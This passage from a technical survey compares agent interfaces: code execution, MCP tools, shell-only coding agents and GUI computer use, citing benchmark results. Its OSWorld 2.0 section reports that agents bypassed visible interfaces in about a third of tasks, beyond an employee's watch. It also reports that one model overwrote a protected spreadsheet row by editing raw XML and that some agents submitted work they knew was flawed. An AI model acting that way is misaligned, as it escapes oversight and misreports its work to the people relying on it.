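Anthropic and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, have published much larger figures. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* proposes storing each tool's definition as a file. The agent lists the folders and opens only the files it needs, which in the post's example cuts token use by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000.

Cloudflare's Varda and Pai described in *Code Mode* how they converted MCP tools into functions in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. They called the results "striking" but gave no measurements. Carey's *Code Mode*, a 2026 post with the same main title, gave figures for token use. Describing each of the more than 2,500 operations in Cloudflare's API as a separate tool would take 1.17 million tokens, more than the context window of the leading models at the time. Cloudflare instead used two tools, `search()` and `execute()`,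 which both accept JavaScript and together take about 1,000 tokens to describe.

That percentage covers only the tool descriptions the model reads before it starts work, not the scripts it then writes, the search results it reads or any failed attempts. Carey's example, in which an agent inspects a website's protection against denial-of-service attacks, takes four calls, each with its own code and output. Neither Carey nor Anthropic's post reports how often agents completed their tasks or what whole tasks cost. As Yang, Yu and Desell point out, none of these posts includes results from a coding benchmark.

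Much of the advertised saving doesn't depend on code. PayPal's gateway cut its tool descriptions by about 99% while still using structured calls. Carey objects to ordinary tool search because someone has to maintain and evaluate the search function, and because every tool it finds still takes up context. Both points are fair, but they concern the size of what remains after a cut that either code or structured calls can make.

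Anthropic has measured more modest gains from programmatic tool calling. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reported that average token use on complex research tasks fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297, while scores on two accuracy tests rose by 2.9 and 4.7 points. The company's current documentation reports 38% fewer billed input tokens on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. For customers' requests that include 10 to 49 tools, Anthropic puts typical savings at 20% to 40%.

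A company planning its budget should expect savings closer to a third than to 99%. Cloudflare is confident enough in code mode to turn it on by default for every MCP server portal (*Code mode for MCP server portals*, 2026). These portals combine several MCP servers behind one address.

### When the model has to read each result

Suppose the employee also wants any ticket that is waiting on a supplier left open. A script can search for the word "supplier", but it will miss a comment like "Dell is shipping the part in May". The model has to read all 40 tickets, so their text enters its context whichever interface it uses. Code can still help by printing only the latest comment from each ticket, but most of the savings on the search results are gone.

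Anthropic tested programmatic calling on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies. Scores didn't change, and costs rose by about 8%. An agent there usually makes one or two calls, reads the results and decides what to do next. Starting a container and writing a script add to the cost even when there is nothing to loop over. Developers who run the code themselves also have to maintain a sandbox.

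OpenAI advises direct calls in such cases and, by default, for actions that change data or need approval. The help-desk job ends with 80 actions of this kind. An agent following this advice would use a program to find and filter the tickets, then close them and message their owners with direct calls in two batches. It would use close to the 101,500 tokens of the parallel method, since nearly all of those tokens come from closing the tickets and sending the messages.

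A developer can let the program make the changes anyway. In OpenAI's system, a tool that requires approval can pause the program until someone agrees, but an employee who gets 40 requests in a row may stop reading them. Without approval, a program that searches for `9d` instead of `90d` could close hundreds of active tickets before the model sees any output.

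## The case for commands designed for the model, and the reply that a shell is enough

A command's designer can guard against a slip like `9d`. If an agent types `tickets close --idle 9d`, the command could report that 612 tickets match and close them only after a second command. The designer of an agent-computer interface (ACI) makes many such choices, including which commands the model gets, how much text they return and which mistakes they block.

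Researchers have tested these choices mostly on coding agents, whose work is easy to grade because the tests either pass or fail.

### SWE-agent's commands

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of the agent-computer interface (ACI), arguing that language models are a new kind of user. A person can skim past irrelevant output, but a model has to process every line, and the extra text can make its next decision worse. The Linux shell also has no simple command for changing a few lines of a file. When an agent changes them with a general text tool such as `sed`, the shell usually prints nothing, whether or not the edit was right.

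SWE-agent kept the shell and added a small set of commands. Three of them search for file names or for text inside files. If a search finds more than 50 matches, the agent gets no results, only a suggestion to write a more specific query.

To read a file, the agent opens it in a viewer that shows up to 100 lines at a time, and then scrolls or jumps to a line number. Here is a shortened view of a hypothetical file from the help desk's own code:

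```
[File: helpdesk/filters.py (412 lines total)]
(180 lines above)
181: def is_stale(ticket, days=90):
182:     idle = today() - ticket.last_update
183:     return idle.days > days
(229 lines below)
```

The line numbers matter because the editor uses them. To count a ticket as stale on day 90 instead of day 91, the agent replaces line 183:

```
edit 183:183
    return idle.days >= days
end_of_edit
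```

Before accepting the edit, SWE-agent runs a linter, a program that checks code for errors. If the model forgets to indent the new line, Python can't run the file, so SWE-agent discards the edit, shows the error with the code before and after the change, and asks the model to try again. If the edit is valid, the viewer displays the new version at once.

The harness also shortens the model's history by keeping only the last five outputs in full and reducing each older one to a single line. When a command prints nothing, the harness returns a message that the command ran successfully.

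### Where the 10.7 points came from

SWE-agent was tested on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub. An agent gets the issue and the code, and its fix counts only if the project's tests pass. SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the issues with GPT-4 Turbo. The previous best system, which retrieved files and wrote a fix without running anything, had solved 3.8%.

Yang and colleagues tested how much the commands contributed using SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 issues. SWE-agent solved 18.0% of them and an agent with only a shell solved 7.3%, a widely cited gain of 10.7 points.

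That figure is somewhat too high, because SWE-agent's prompt contained a worked example of a solved issue and the shell agent's didn't. The gap was 7 points when both had an example (the shell agent then solved 11.0%) and 9 points when neither did (SWE-agent then solved 16.3%). Either is still a large gain from changing only the interface.

Yang and colleagues then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time:

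| Version of SWE-agent | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Full design | 18.0% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Editor without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| Full history instead of the last five outputs | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

The edit command mattered most. Without it, the agent had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, which is awkward for multi-line edits.

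A purpose-built command can hurt performance if its designer copies what works for people. In one version of the search commands, the agent stepped through matches with `next` and `prev`, as a programmer does in an editor such as VSCode. It tended to repeat `next` until it had seen every match, which used up its budget, and it did worse than with no search commands.

A three-point difference is only nine of the 300 issues, so the smaller effects in the table may be partly luck. But the agent's editing record supports the syntax check. Over the full benchmark, 51.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's runs included at least one failed edit. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure. Because the model recovers so poorly from failed edits, it benefits from an editor that keeps broken code out of the file.

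### A hundred lines and a shell

The SWE-agent team later made the best-known argument against commands designed for the model. The *mini-swe-agent* page on PyPI, the Python package index, describes an agent whose core is about 100 lines of Python and whose only tool is bash. It has no file viewer, search commands or editor that checks changes, and it keeps the whole history instead of shortening old outputs. Each command runs in a new process, so changing folders in one command doesn't affect the next.

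With Gemini 3 Pro, mini-SWE-agent scored over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that human reviewers checked. The agent's developers write that they once emphasized special interfaces, but that with more capable models "a lot of this is not needed at all". They now recommend mini-SWE-agent as the default, and SWE-agent for people who want to experiment with tools. The maintainers of SWE-bench also use mini-SWE-agent to compare language models, because it gives every model the same minimal setup.

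This is good evidence that a strong model can fix most of these issues with a shell, but it doesn't show that SWE-agent's commands have stopped helping. The 74% and the earlier 18% come from different sets of issues and from models about two generations apart, and a strong model might do even better with a good editor. To find out, researchers have to give the same model the same tasks with and without the special tools, as three studies did in 2026.

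### Solving an issue once and solving it every time

The experiment by Xu and colleagues keeps the agent's abilities roughly constant and varies how the tools package them. The baseline of its six setups is plain bash, and the setup closest to SWE-agent adds simple tools for searching, viewing, editing and creating files. Two more use plain-English search and Python, and the last two add a scratchpad for notes or a tool for tracking hypotheses about the bug.

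Three models, Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted each of 65 issues ten times in each setup, for 11,700 runs. The issues came from SWE-bench Live, a version of SWE-bench designed to avoid issues that models may have seen in training.

Each model succeeded on a similar share of attempts in all six setups. But agents with the same average can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the issues and never solves the rest, while another solves every issue on half its attempts. Both have a solve rate of 50%, but only the first solves any issue reliably.

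A measure called pass^k separates the two. It estimates the chance that k attempts at the same issue will all succeed. If an agent succeeds on c of n attempts, then for that issue:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes, and researchers average this share over all the issues. With ten attempts and k = 5, the first agent above scores 0.5 and the second scores C(5, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1/252, or about 0.004. Even rare failures lower the score sharply when k is large. For example, nine successes in ten attempts give a pass^5 of 0.5 and a pass^9 of 0.1.

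Only the simple tools improved pass^k for all three models. These are the scores for nine attempts, as percentages:

| Model | Bash only | Bash and simple tools | Python only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% | 25.2% |

Qwen's score rose by a factor of 4.7, but over 65 issues that only means going from reliably solving about one issue to about six. Sonnet gained two issues and Kimi about one. Xu and colleagues found similar gains when they tripled the number of attempts for Qwen and Kimi, so luck in individual runs probably doesn't explain them. The sample is still only 65 issues, but the simple tools also raised pass^5 overall for both models on a wider set of coding tasks.

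The tools probably made the results steadier by preventing clumsy mistakes. With bash alone, Qwen made 3.11 errors per run in handling its environment, compared with 0.35 for Kimi and 0.54 for Sonnet. The simple tools cut Qwen's broken edits from 1.64 per run to 0.19 and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. But errors such as naming a file that doesn't exist rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the tools report mistakes that bash would let pass. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether fewer errors caused the steadier results. Still, these are the kinds of errors SWE-agent's editor was built to stop, and the two stronger models rarely make them.

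The more ambitious tools helped less. With plain-English search, every model found more of the relevant files but also more irrelevant ones. The search tool raised pass^9 for Qwen and Sonnet but lowered it for Kimi. Models mostly used the scratchpad to repeat reasoning they would have written anyway, and seldom recorded more than one hypothesis.

### Fewer turns, longer edits

Python was the most efficient of the six setups, cutting the number of steps by up to 41.6% and token use by up to 56.3%, with similar solve rates. Sonnet, for example, went from 80 steps per run to 55. The models read and wrote roughly as much text in total as before, or somewhat less, but did more in each step, so the harness resent the growing history fewer times. Sonnet also wasted fewer tokens on rewriting files. In bash it often rewrote a whole file several times before running anything, whereas in Python it tended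 to edit and test in the same action.

With the simple tools, the stronger models, Kimi and Sonnet, used 20% more input tokens. They already combined several operations in one bash command, and separate tools for viewing and editing split that work into more turns. Sonnet's pass^9 did rise by three points. Qwen used 32% fewer input tokens with the tools because it combined operations less often and made fewer errors with them.

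These savings depend on the agent and the task, as *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* shows. Yang, Yu and Desell tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent worked with three sets of tools: its normal set, a set with a shell but no file-editing tools, and a single tool called `execute_code`, which runs Python and bash in a session that persists between calls. The researchers used 93 computation tasks, such as data processing and numerical problems, and 100 issues from SWE-bench. They deleted the projects' version history so an agent couldn't look up the real fix. Each agent attempted every task three times with each set of tools.

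The table compares `execute_code` with the cheaper of the other two sets, which was the shell set for computation and the normal set for repairs.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost | Statistically significant cost change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% | Yes |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% | No |
| Repairs | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% | No |
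| Repairs | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% | Yes |

None of the differences in pass rate was significant either, but the choice of tools sometimes had a large effect on cost.

Claude Code's higher cost on repairs could be chance, but its output tokens rose by 39.9%, which almost certainly isn't. Yang, Yu and Desell attribute much of the rise to edit friction, the extra text an agent has to write when it has no editing tool. Claude Code's normal `Edit` tool needs little more than the file's name, the old text and the new text. With only `execute_code`, the one-character fix to the help desk's filter becomes a small program:

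```python
from pathlib import Path
p = Path("helpdesk/filters.py")
text = p.read_text()
old = "return idle.days > days"
assert text.count(old) == 1
p.write_text(text.replace(old, "return idle.days >= days"))
```

The increase in output tokens grew with the amount of editing. Claude Code wrote about 2,650 more output tokens than with its normal tools on issues with smaller patches, and about 6,380 more on issues with larger patches. Editing does not explain the whole gap, since the researchers estimate that around 4,000 tokens of it would remain even for a patch of zero length.

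Much of the rest of the extra cost came from runs in which the agent kept working on issues it couldn't solve. On the 49 issues that Claude Code usually solved with every set of tools, the extra cost of `execute_code` fell from 14.4% to 4.1%, though output tokens were still 44% higher.

Codex saved money on the same issues, and Yang, Yu and Desell give two reasons. One is call batching, where a single script does the work of several tool calls. In one run, a single script looked up three things that took Codex's normal tools three commands. Codex averaged 17.1 tool calls per run with `execute_code` and 22.9 with its normal tools. The other reason is that its scripts printed less. The longest 1% of outputs began at about 40,000 characters with the normal tools, where Codex cuts them off, and at about 17,000 with scripts.

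Trimming the output seems to matter more than batching commands. Codex queried the model about 18 times per run either way, because it could already send several commands at once. So batching didn't save turns here, whereas Python did for Xu and colleagues' agents. The paper doesn't measure the two effects separately.

Simply taking tools away didn't help Codex. On repairs, the shell without editing tools was its most expensive set, 4.8% above the normal one.

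One weakness of the Codex results is that Codex has no setting to turn off its patch tool, so the researchers could only tell the model not to use it. The model mostly complied. An audit of 110 log files found four uses in the `execute_code` runs, compared with 344 in the normal ones. The researchers also created the computation tasks themselves, all in Python, so the 24.6% saving is less certain for other kinds of work.

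### Models that struggle with a shell

In those two studies, the choice of tools hardly affected how many tasks an agent completed. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found much larger effects for some models. They tested four open-weight models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. One version of their agent had eight tools, including bash and separate tools to read, search and edit files. The other had only bash for this work. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

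| Model | SWE-bench, all tools | SWE-bench, bash only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

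Of the three Nemotron models, the smallest needs the tools, the middle one does slightly better with them, and the largest solves more tasks with bash alone, at a much lower cost. On SWE-bench, the largest model's cost per solved issue falls from about $3.54 with the tools to $1.60 with bash alone, because it writes bigger pieces of code at once. The median size of its largest edit rises from 18 lines to 54, and the number of times it goes back to patch a file it has already edited falls from 4.6 to 1.5 per issue.

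The smallest model struggled with bash alone partly because it called tools that it had learned in training but that this agent didn't have. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such a call. Some of those runs might have succeeded if the harness had answered with a reminder to use bash. The model's low cost with bash isn't an advantage, because many runs stopped early.

Mistral is an exception. It was the best of the four on SWE-bench with all the tools, but it lost 23 points without them, and 32.8% of its bash-only runs ended before it had edited any file. On Terminal-Bench it solved more tasks with bash alone, though at a higher cost. When it had all the tools, it already used bash for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench, compared with 40% on SWE-bench. How well a model works with only a shell therefore depends on the task, and a developer can't infer it from the model's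 overall strength or even from how well it handles a different kind of task.

Four of the eight differences in success are statistically significant: both differences for the smallest model, and the SWE-bench differences for the largest model and Mistral. Fan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, and Terminal-Bench, with 89 tasks, can detect only large effects. The file tools also come with their own instructions, refuse to edit a file the agent hasn't read, and check Python files after each edit, much as SWE-agent's linter does, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these helped the smallest model. The largest model did well without any of them, including the kind of check that seemed to help GPT-4 Turbo in 2024.

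### What interface design still buys in coding

The results of these studies are more consistent than they seem. The large changes in solved tasks come from models that failed when they had only a shell, because they called tools that weren't available or stopped before editing anything. In the other two studies, the models could work with the tools they were given, and they solved about the same number of issues with different tools. Strong models also perform similarly across interfaces in office tasks. For such models, a well-designed coding interface now mainly improves consistency and lowers costs.

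Better feedback from tools doesn't necessarily lead to more fixes either, since getting an agent out of a loop doesn't help much if it has misunderstood the bug. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) added a monitor to SWE-agent that stepped in when the agent repeated failed commands or got stuck in a loop. Over 1,350 runs on 90 bugs, the agent usually changed course after a justified warning about a longer detour, but its overall repair rate stayed close to the rate without the monitor.

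The value of consistency depends on how the work is checked. If a good test suite can reject bad fixes, a developer can rerun a cheap agent after an occasional failure. If the agent works overnight and nobody reviews the result, even a gain of a few points in pass^k may justify paying a fifth more for input tokens.

Developers may be able to give an agent both easy edits and efficient loops. Editing is awkward with `execute_code` because it comes without an editing tool, but a developer could add an `edit()` function to the Python session, with SWE-agent's syntax check built in. The agent could then make a small change with one line of code and combine it with searches and tests in the same script. None of the three studies tried this.

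A shell also suits coding unusually well, because the agent works with files and programs that a shell can already reach. It can't reach the help desk's tickets unless the help desk has an API or a command for them.

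## The case for controlling the graphical interface

A help desk with no API still has a web page where employees close tickets. An agent that can see the page and control a mouse and keyboard can close them too. Nobody has to build it a tool or a command first, but it has to do the job one screen at a time.

### One action on the screen

Suppose the agent has filtered the list to the 40 stale tickets and needs to open number 1182. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task and some recent history. For the OS-Omni benchmark, Shen and colleagues supply the current screenshot plus the last three steps and their screenshots. The model looks for the row with ticket 1182, picks a point inside it and returns a click at that point's coordinates, such as (412, 306). Researchers call this step grounding, because it ties an intended action to a place on the screen.

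If the harness shrank the screenshot to save tokens, it has to scale the coordinates back up before moving the pointer. After clicking, it waits, because a page that takes two seconds to load looks unchanged after one. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, the harness pauses for three seconds after every action before taking the next screenshot.

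A near miss can be worse than an obvious failure. If the rows are 24 pixels high, a click 24 pixels too low opens the ticket below, 1183, and the agent may then carry out every remaining step correctly on the wrong ticket. ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding by having models point to elements in screenshots of crowded professional software. OpenAI's launch post for its September model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 92.7% on this test, compared with 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

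The target can also move. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a promotional pop-up drifts across a hotel booking page. An agent chose the right coordinates for the close button from the screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

### Pixels or text

An agent that uses the accessibility tree can refer to an element by its tag, such as `ref_31` for the "Close ticket" button, instead of estimating its coordinates. The harness can look up the button's position when it clicks, which would help with a pop-up that moves. On a simple page, the tree's text may also take fewer tokens than an image.

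An accessibility tree may show a chart or drawing canvas as one unlabelled element, or leave it out. OS-Omni supports screenshots, trees or both, but Shen and colleagues ran their main experiments on screenshots alone because every platform can supply them. In some of their tasks, an Android phone appears as a live picture in a desktop window, and the desktop's tree wouldn't normally describe the buttons inside that picture.

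A compromise called Set-of-Marks, which the original *OSWorld* benchmark also tested, draws numbered labels over the elements in a screenshot so that the model can choose an element by its number. This still requires a way to find the elements first.

The tree is probably the better choice for the help desk's web page. But the agent may have only pixels to work with in a 20-year-old accounting program, or in one that runs on a remote server and sends back only a picture.

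### What the screen gives an agent

The main argument for GUI control is that it works across many applications and devices. When OpenAI launched Astra, Franzen (2026) described the appeal to companies in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* as not having to build an API integration for every application an agent needs. OpenAI had made much the same argument in January 2025 for its first computer-using agent, saying it worked across different environments with "a single general action space". OS-Omni's agents use the same basic clicks, keystrokes and gestures on Windows, macOS, Linux, Android, iOS and the web, and the harness translates each click into an input the device accepts.

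The application's interface also guides the agent as it guides an employee. The help desk might grey out the "Close" button until someone picks a reason, or warn that a ticket has an unfinished sub-task. A script that writes straight to the database would not trigger the warning. In an OSWorld 2.0 task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 similarly bypassed the interface by editing the spreadsheet's underlying XML, and it overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. Claude Opus 4.7, which worked more through the visible interface, kept the workbook's structure intact, though it missed an approval and also failed the task. A good API can enforce the same rules as the interface, so this is more an argument against bypassing an application's rules than against using APIs.

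Some tasks also depend on how things look. An agent that tests a website needs to see that a banner covers the "Buy" button, which may not be obvious from the page's code. But a screen can look right when the data is wrong. Shen and colleagues found agents that produced a correct-looking document but never saved it in the required form. Whoever controls the text on a page can also write it to deceive the agent.

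Finally, an employee who can't read Python can still watch the agent and take over the mouse if it opens the wrong ticket. This only works while the agent uses the visible interface. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed that interface in about a third of tasks, for instance by using the browser to extract data from inside a web application.

### Time and tokens

Suppose each ticket takes six actions: open it, open the status menu, choose "Closed", click the message box, type the message and send it, which returns the agent to the list. Closing 40 tickets then takes 240 actions. If the agent pauses for three seconds after each one, it spends 12 minutes waiting for the screen, not counting the model's processing time. People doing OS-Omni's tasks averaged 67.5 steps in 201 seconds, or about three seconds a step, including the time to look, decide and click.

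Screenshots also make the history long. Suppose each one takes 1,500 tokens and each action another 100. With the same 10,000-token opening prompt as in the earlier ticket calculations, an agent that keeps every screenshot reads about 48.3 million input tokens over 240 turns. Keeping only the latest four, as OS-Omni does, cuts this to about 3.9 million, still about 90 times the script's 43,000. The agent then can't see a number it read ten screens ago unless it wrote the number down. Shen and colleagues found that losing information between applications was one of four common kinds of error.

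Agents can save turns by requesting several actions at once. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 191 turns per task with one action per turn and 103 when it could batch them, and it completed slightly more tasks with batching. The cost barely changed, at about $72 per task compared with $76. An agent must choose the whole batch before it sees the result of the first action, so batching suits a predictable form better than an unfamiliar menu.

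Agents that control the graphical interface are getting faster and cheaper. OpenAI estimates from simulations that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that work offline, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median task in the full benchmark takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, so even a slow agent can finish a long task sooner than a person. Steel.dev, which tracks results on the benchmark, lists an agent from the company Simular that costs $15.70 per task and completes more tasks than Opus 4.8 did.

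### A chain of 240 actions

Long chains are a more serious problem than slow ones. If each action succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, the chance that all 240 succeed is

0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.09

So an agent that almost never makes a mistake would finish the job perfectly about one time in eleven. To do so 90% of the time, it could make only about one error in every 2,300 actions.

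The same agent would handle any one ticket correctly 94% of the time (0.99⁶) and would get between 37 and 38 of the 40 right on average. The 94% figure is the relevant success rate if the employee can accept two or three mistakes, but if all 40 tickets must be right, the rate is 9%.

Real agents do better than 9% because they can repair mistakes. If the agent opens the wrong menu, the next screenshot shows it, and the agent can press Escape and try again. Let p be the chance that an action goes wrong, r the share of errors the agent repairs and n the number of actions. Then:

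chance of a perfect result = (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ

With a 1% chance of error at each of 240 steps, repairing half the errors raises the chance of success to 30%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 79%. The agent can also check its work at the end by filtering the list again and closing any stale tickets that are still open, no matter which clicks went wrong.

Errors aren't independent either. An agent that has worked out how to close one ticket will probably close the next one correctly, while one that has confused "Closed" with "On hold" may get all 40 wrong. For a given average error rate, this clustering makes perfect runs more likely. In the extreme case, an agent that gets every action wrong in one run out of 100 and every action right in the other 99 is still 99% reliable per action, but has a 99% chance of a perfect run.

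Some mistakes are hard to notice or undo. A second search for stale tickets won't reveal that an owner got the same message twice. In OS-Omni's mock banking app, an agent submitted one transfer twice. In its travel app, an agent made five bookings but duplicated one and left out another.

Agents also seem to spend little effort on repair. OSWorld 2.0 found that recovering from errors and fixing them made up less than 7% of the activity of every model examined. Some agents noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may check their work more. Better checking could raise scores even if agents got no better at clicking.

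### From 15% to 86% on short tasks

The research group XLANG Lab released the original OSWorld in April 2024 (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). Most of its 369 tasks are short, such as filling the background layer of an image with green. Epoch AI found that about 12% need more than 20 steps and only 5% need more than 50.

Early scores were low. Anthropic introduced computer use in October 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 14.9% on the OSWorld benchmark from screenshots alone, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*. OpenAI's first agent reached 38.1% three months later. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the benchmark, and the best system of any kind had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. The human baseline is 72.4%, according to gentic.news.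 Repairs to the tasks may account for a few points of the roughly 70-point rise since 2024, but hardly for all of it.

OSWorld 2.0, released in June, has much longer tasks. In one, the agent files an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and reacting to a new email that arrives halfway through. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The strict score is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, but on OSWorld 2.0 it scored 20.6% strict and 54.8% partial, the best result at the time. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes and none of those that take over 163 minutes.

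Strict scores have risen since then. Steel.dev lists 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 31.4% for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 reached 41.7%, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for that run.

Most published figures for the newest models cover only part of a test. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports scores of 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, a revised test. Astra had scored 72.6% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, so some of the apparent progress probably comes from the change of test.

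OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and promises better computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model is first in Snorkel AI's ranking for Agents' Last Exam v1.1, a test of long professional tasks, with 47.5% to Fable 5.2's 46.9%.

### Which tests measure use of the screen

A high score on one of these tests doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is good with a mouse. In OSWorld 2.0, every agent works from screenshots but can also type commands into a terminal. Terminal commands made up 24.7% of all actions, almost as many as clicks (27.4%). GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the graphical interface.

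*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that Agents' Last Exam openly provides both routes. The benchmark lists graphical software as the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks.

| Test | Model and score | Scoring | Could the agent run code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Fable 5, 86.0% | Whole task | No separate code actions |
| OS-Omni | Opus 5.5, 68.5% | Whole task | No direct access to files or the shell |
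| OSWorld 2.0 | Muse Spark 1.3, 32.0% | Whole task | Yes, in the benchmark team's own runs |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline | Fable 5.2, 89.3% | Partial | Anthropic's page doesn't state this |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 47.5% | Pass rate | Yes |

### Is computer use solved?

In July, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) cited the 20.6% score and argued that the best agents mostly avoid the graphical interface. To buy a train ticket, for example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus skipped the website's buttons and sent a request straight to its API. Steelman Labs thinks they do this because they can't use an interface as well as a person can. It also calls larger models and more tokens a dead end. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it is developing a rival design in which a separate, faster component controls the mouse.

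Two months later, Furze (2026) wrote in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that computer use "has, for the most part, been solved". Furze, a consultant and author who had been using Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, relied on examples from everyday work, many of them from writing the article itself.

Furze and Steelman Labs are judging different jobs. Furze was there to notice a mistake and ask again, and for short tasks like that the OSWorld-Verified scores support the optimism. Steelman Labs' figure covers much longer jobs, most of which take a skilled person over an hour, and counts only those an agent finishes without failing a checkpoint. The figure was out of date within months, and Steelman Labs' prediction about larger models looks doubtful, since general-purpose models produced most of the gains. But even 32% is a long way from solved, and a better score on OSWorld 2.0 wouldn't resolve the complaint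 about avoiding the interface, because an agent can do part of the work in the terminal.

OS-Omni is a better test of that complaint. It has 300 tasks, and its results date from November:

| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
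| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% |

Opus 5.5 has the best overall average, 68.5%, against 77.3% for people. That average weights the 12 tasks that span a computer and a phone as heavily as the 48 tasks on each platform. If every task counts equally, Astra and Opus 5.5 are almost tied at 67.0% and 66.7%, and people score 76.5%. The human testers had basic computer skills and hadn't seen the tasks before, so an expert would presumably score higher.

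The answer therefore depends a good deal on the platform. All three models beat the human testers on Linux, and two beat them on the web, where the help desk runs. On an iPhone, the best model completed little more than half as many tasks as people did. The Linux results may slightly overstate the agents' skill with graphical interfaces, since agents can open a terminal window there and type commands instead.

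OpenAI doesn't regard the problem as solved either. In October, a month after calling Astra the world's best computer-use model, it announced in *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) that it was working with a contracting-software company to train agents on specialised business programs. One aim is for agents to check that their work meets the original requirements.

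## Tool catalogue or terminal: does the format matter, or what it covers?

When a company's software has an API, an agent doesn't have to click through screens. Developers can give it a catalogue of structured tools, usually through MCP, or a terminal where it types commands and calls the API itself. Terminal agents have beaten tool-calling agents in some tests, but they could often do things that the tool-calling agents couldn't. Those results alone therefore don't show that structured tools are a poor format for a language model.

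Suppose the help-desk agent has to merge two duplicate tickets, and it fails with tools but succeeds in a terminal. The catalogue may have no tool for merging, which is a gap in coverage (the share of needed operations that the catalogue offers). Or there may be a `merge_tickets` tool that doesn't let the agent choose which owner to keep. That is a problem of granularity, or how narrowly the designer has defined each tool. The format could be to blame only if the right tool was there, with the right arguments, and the model still used it badly.

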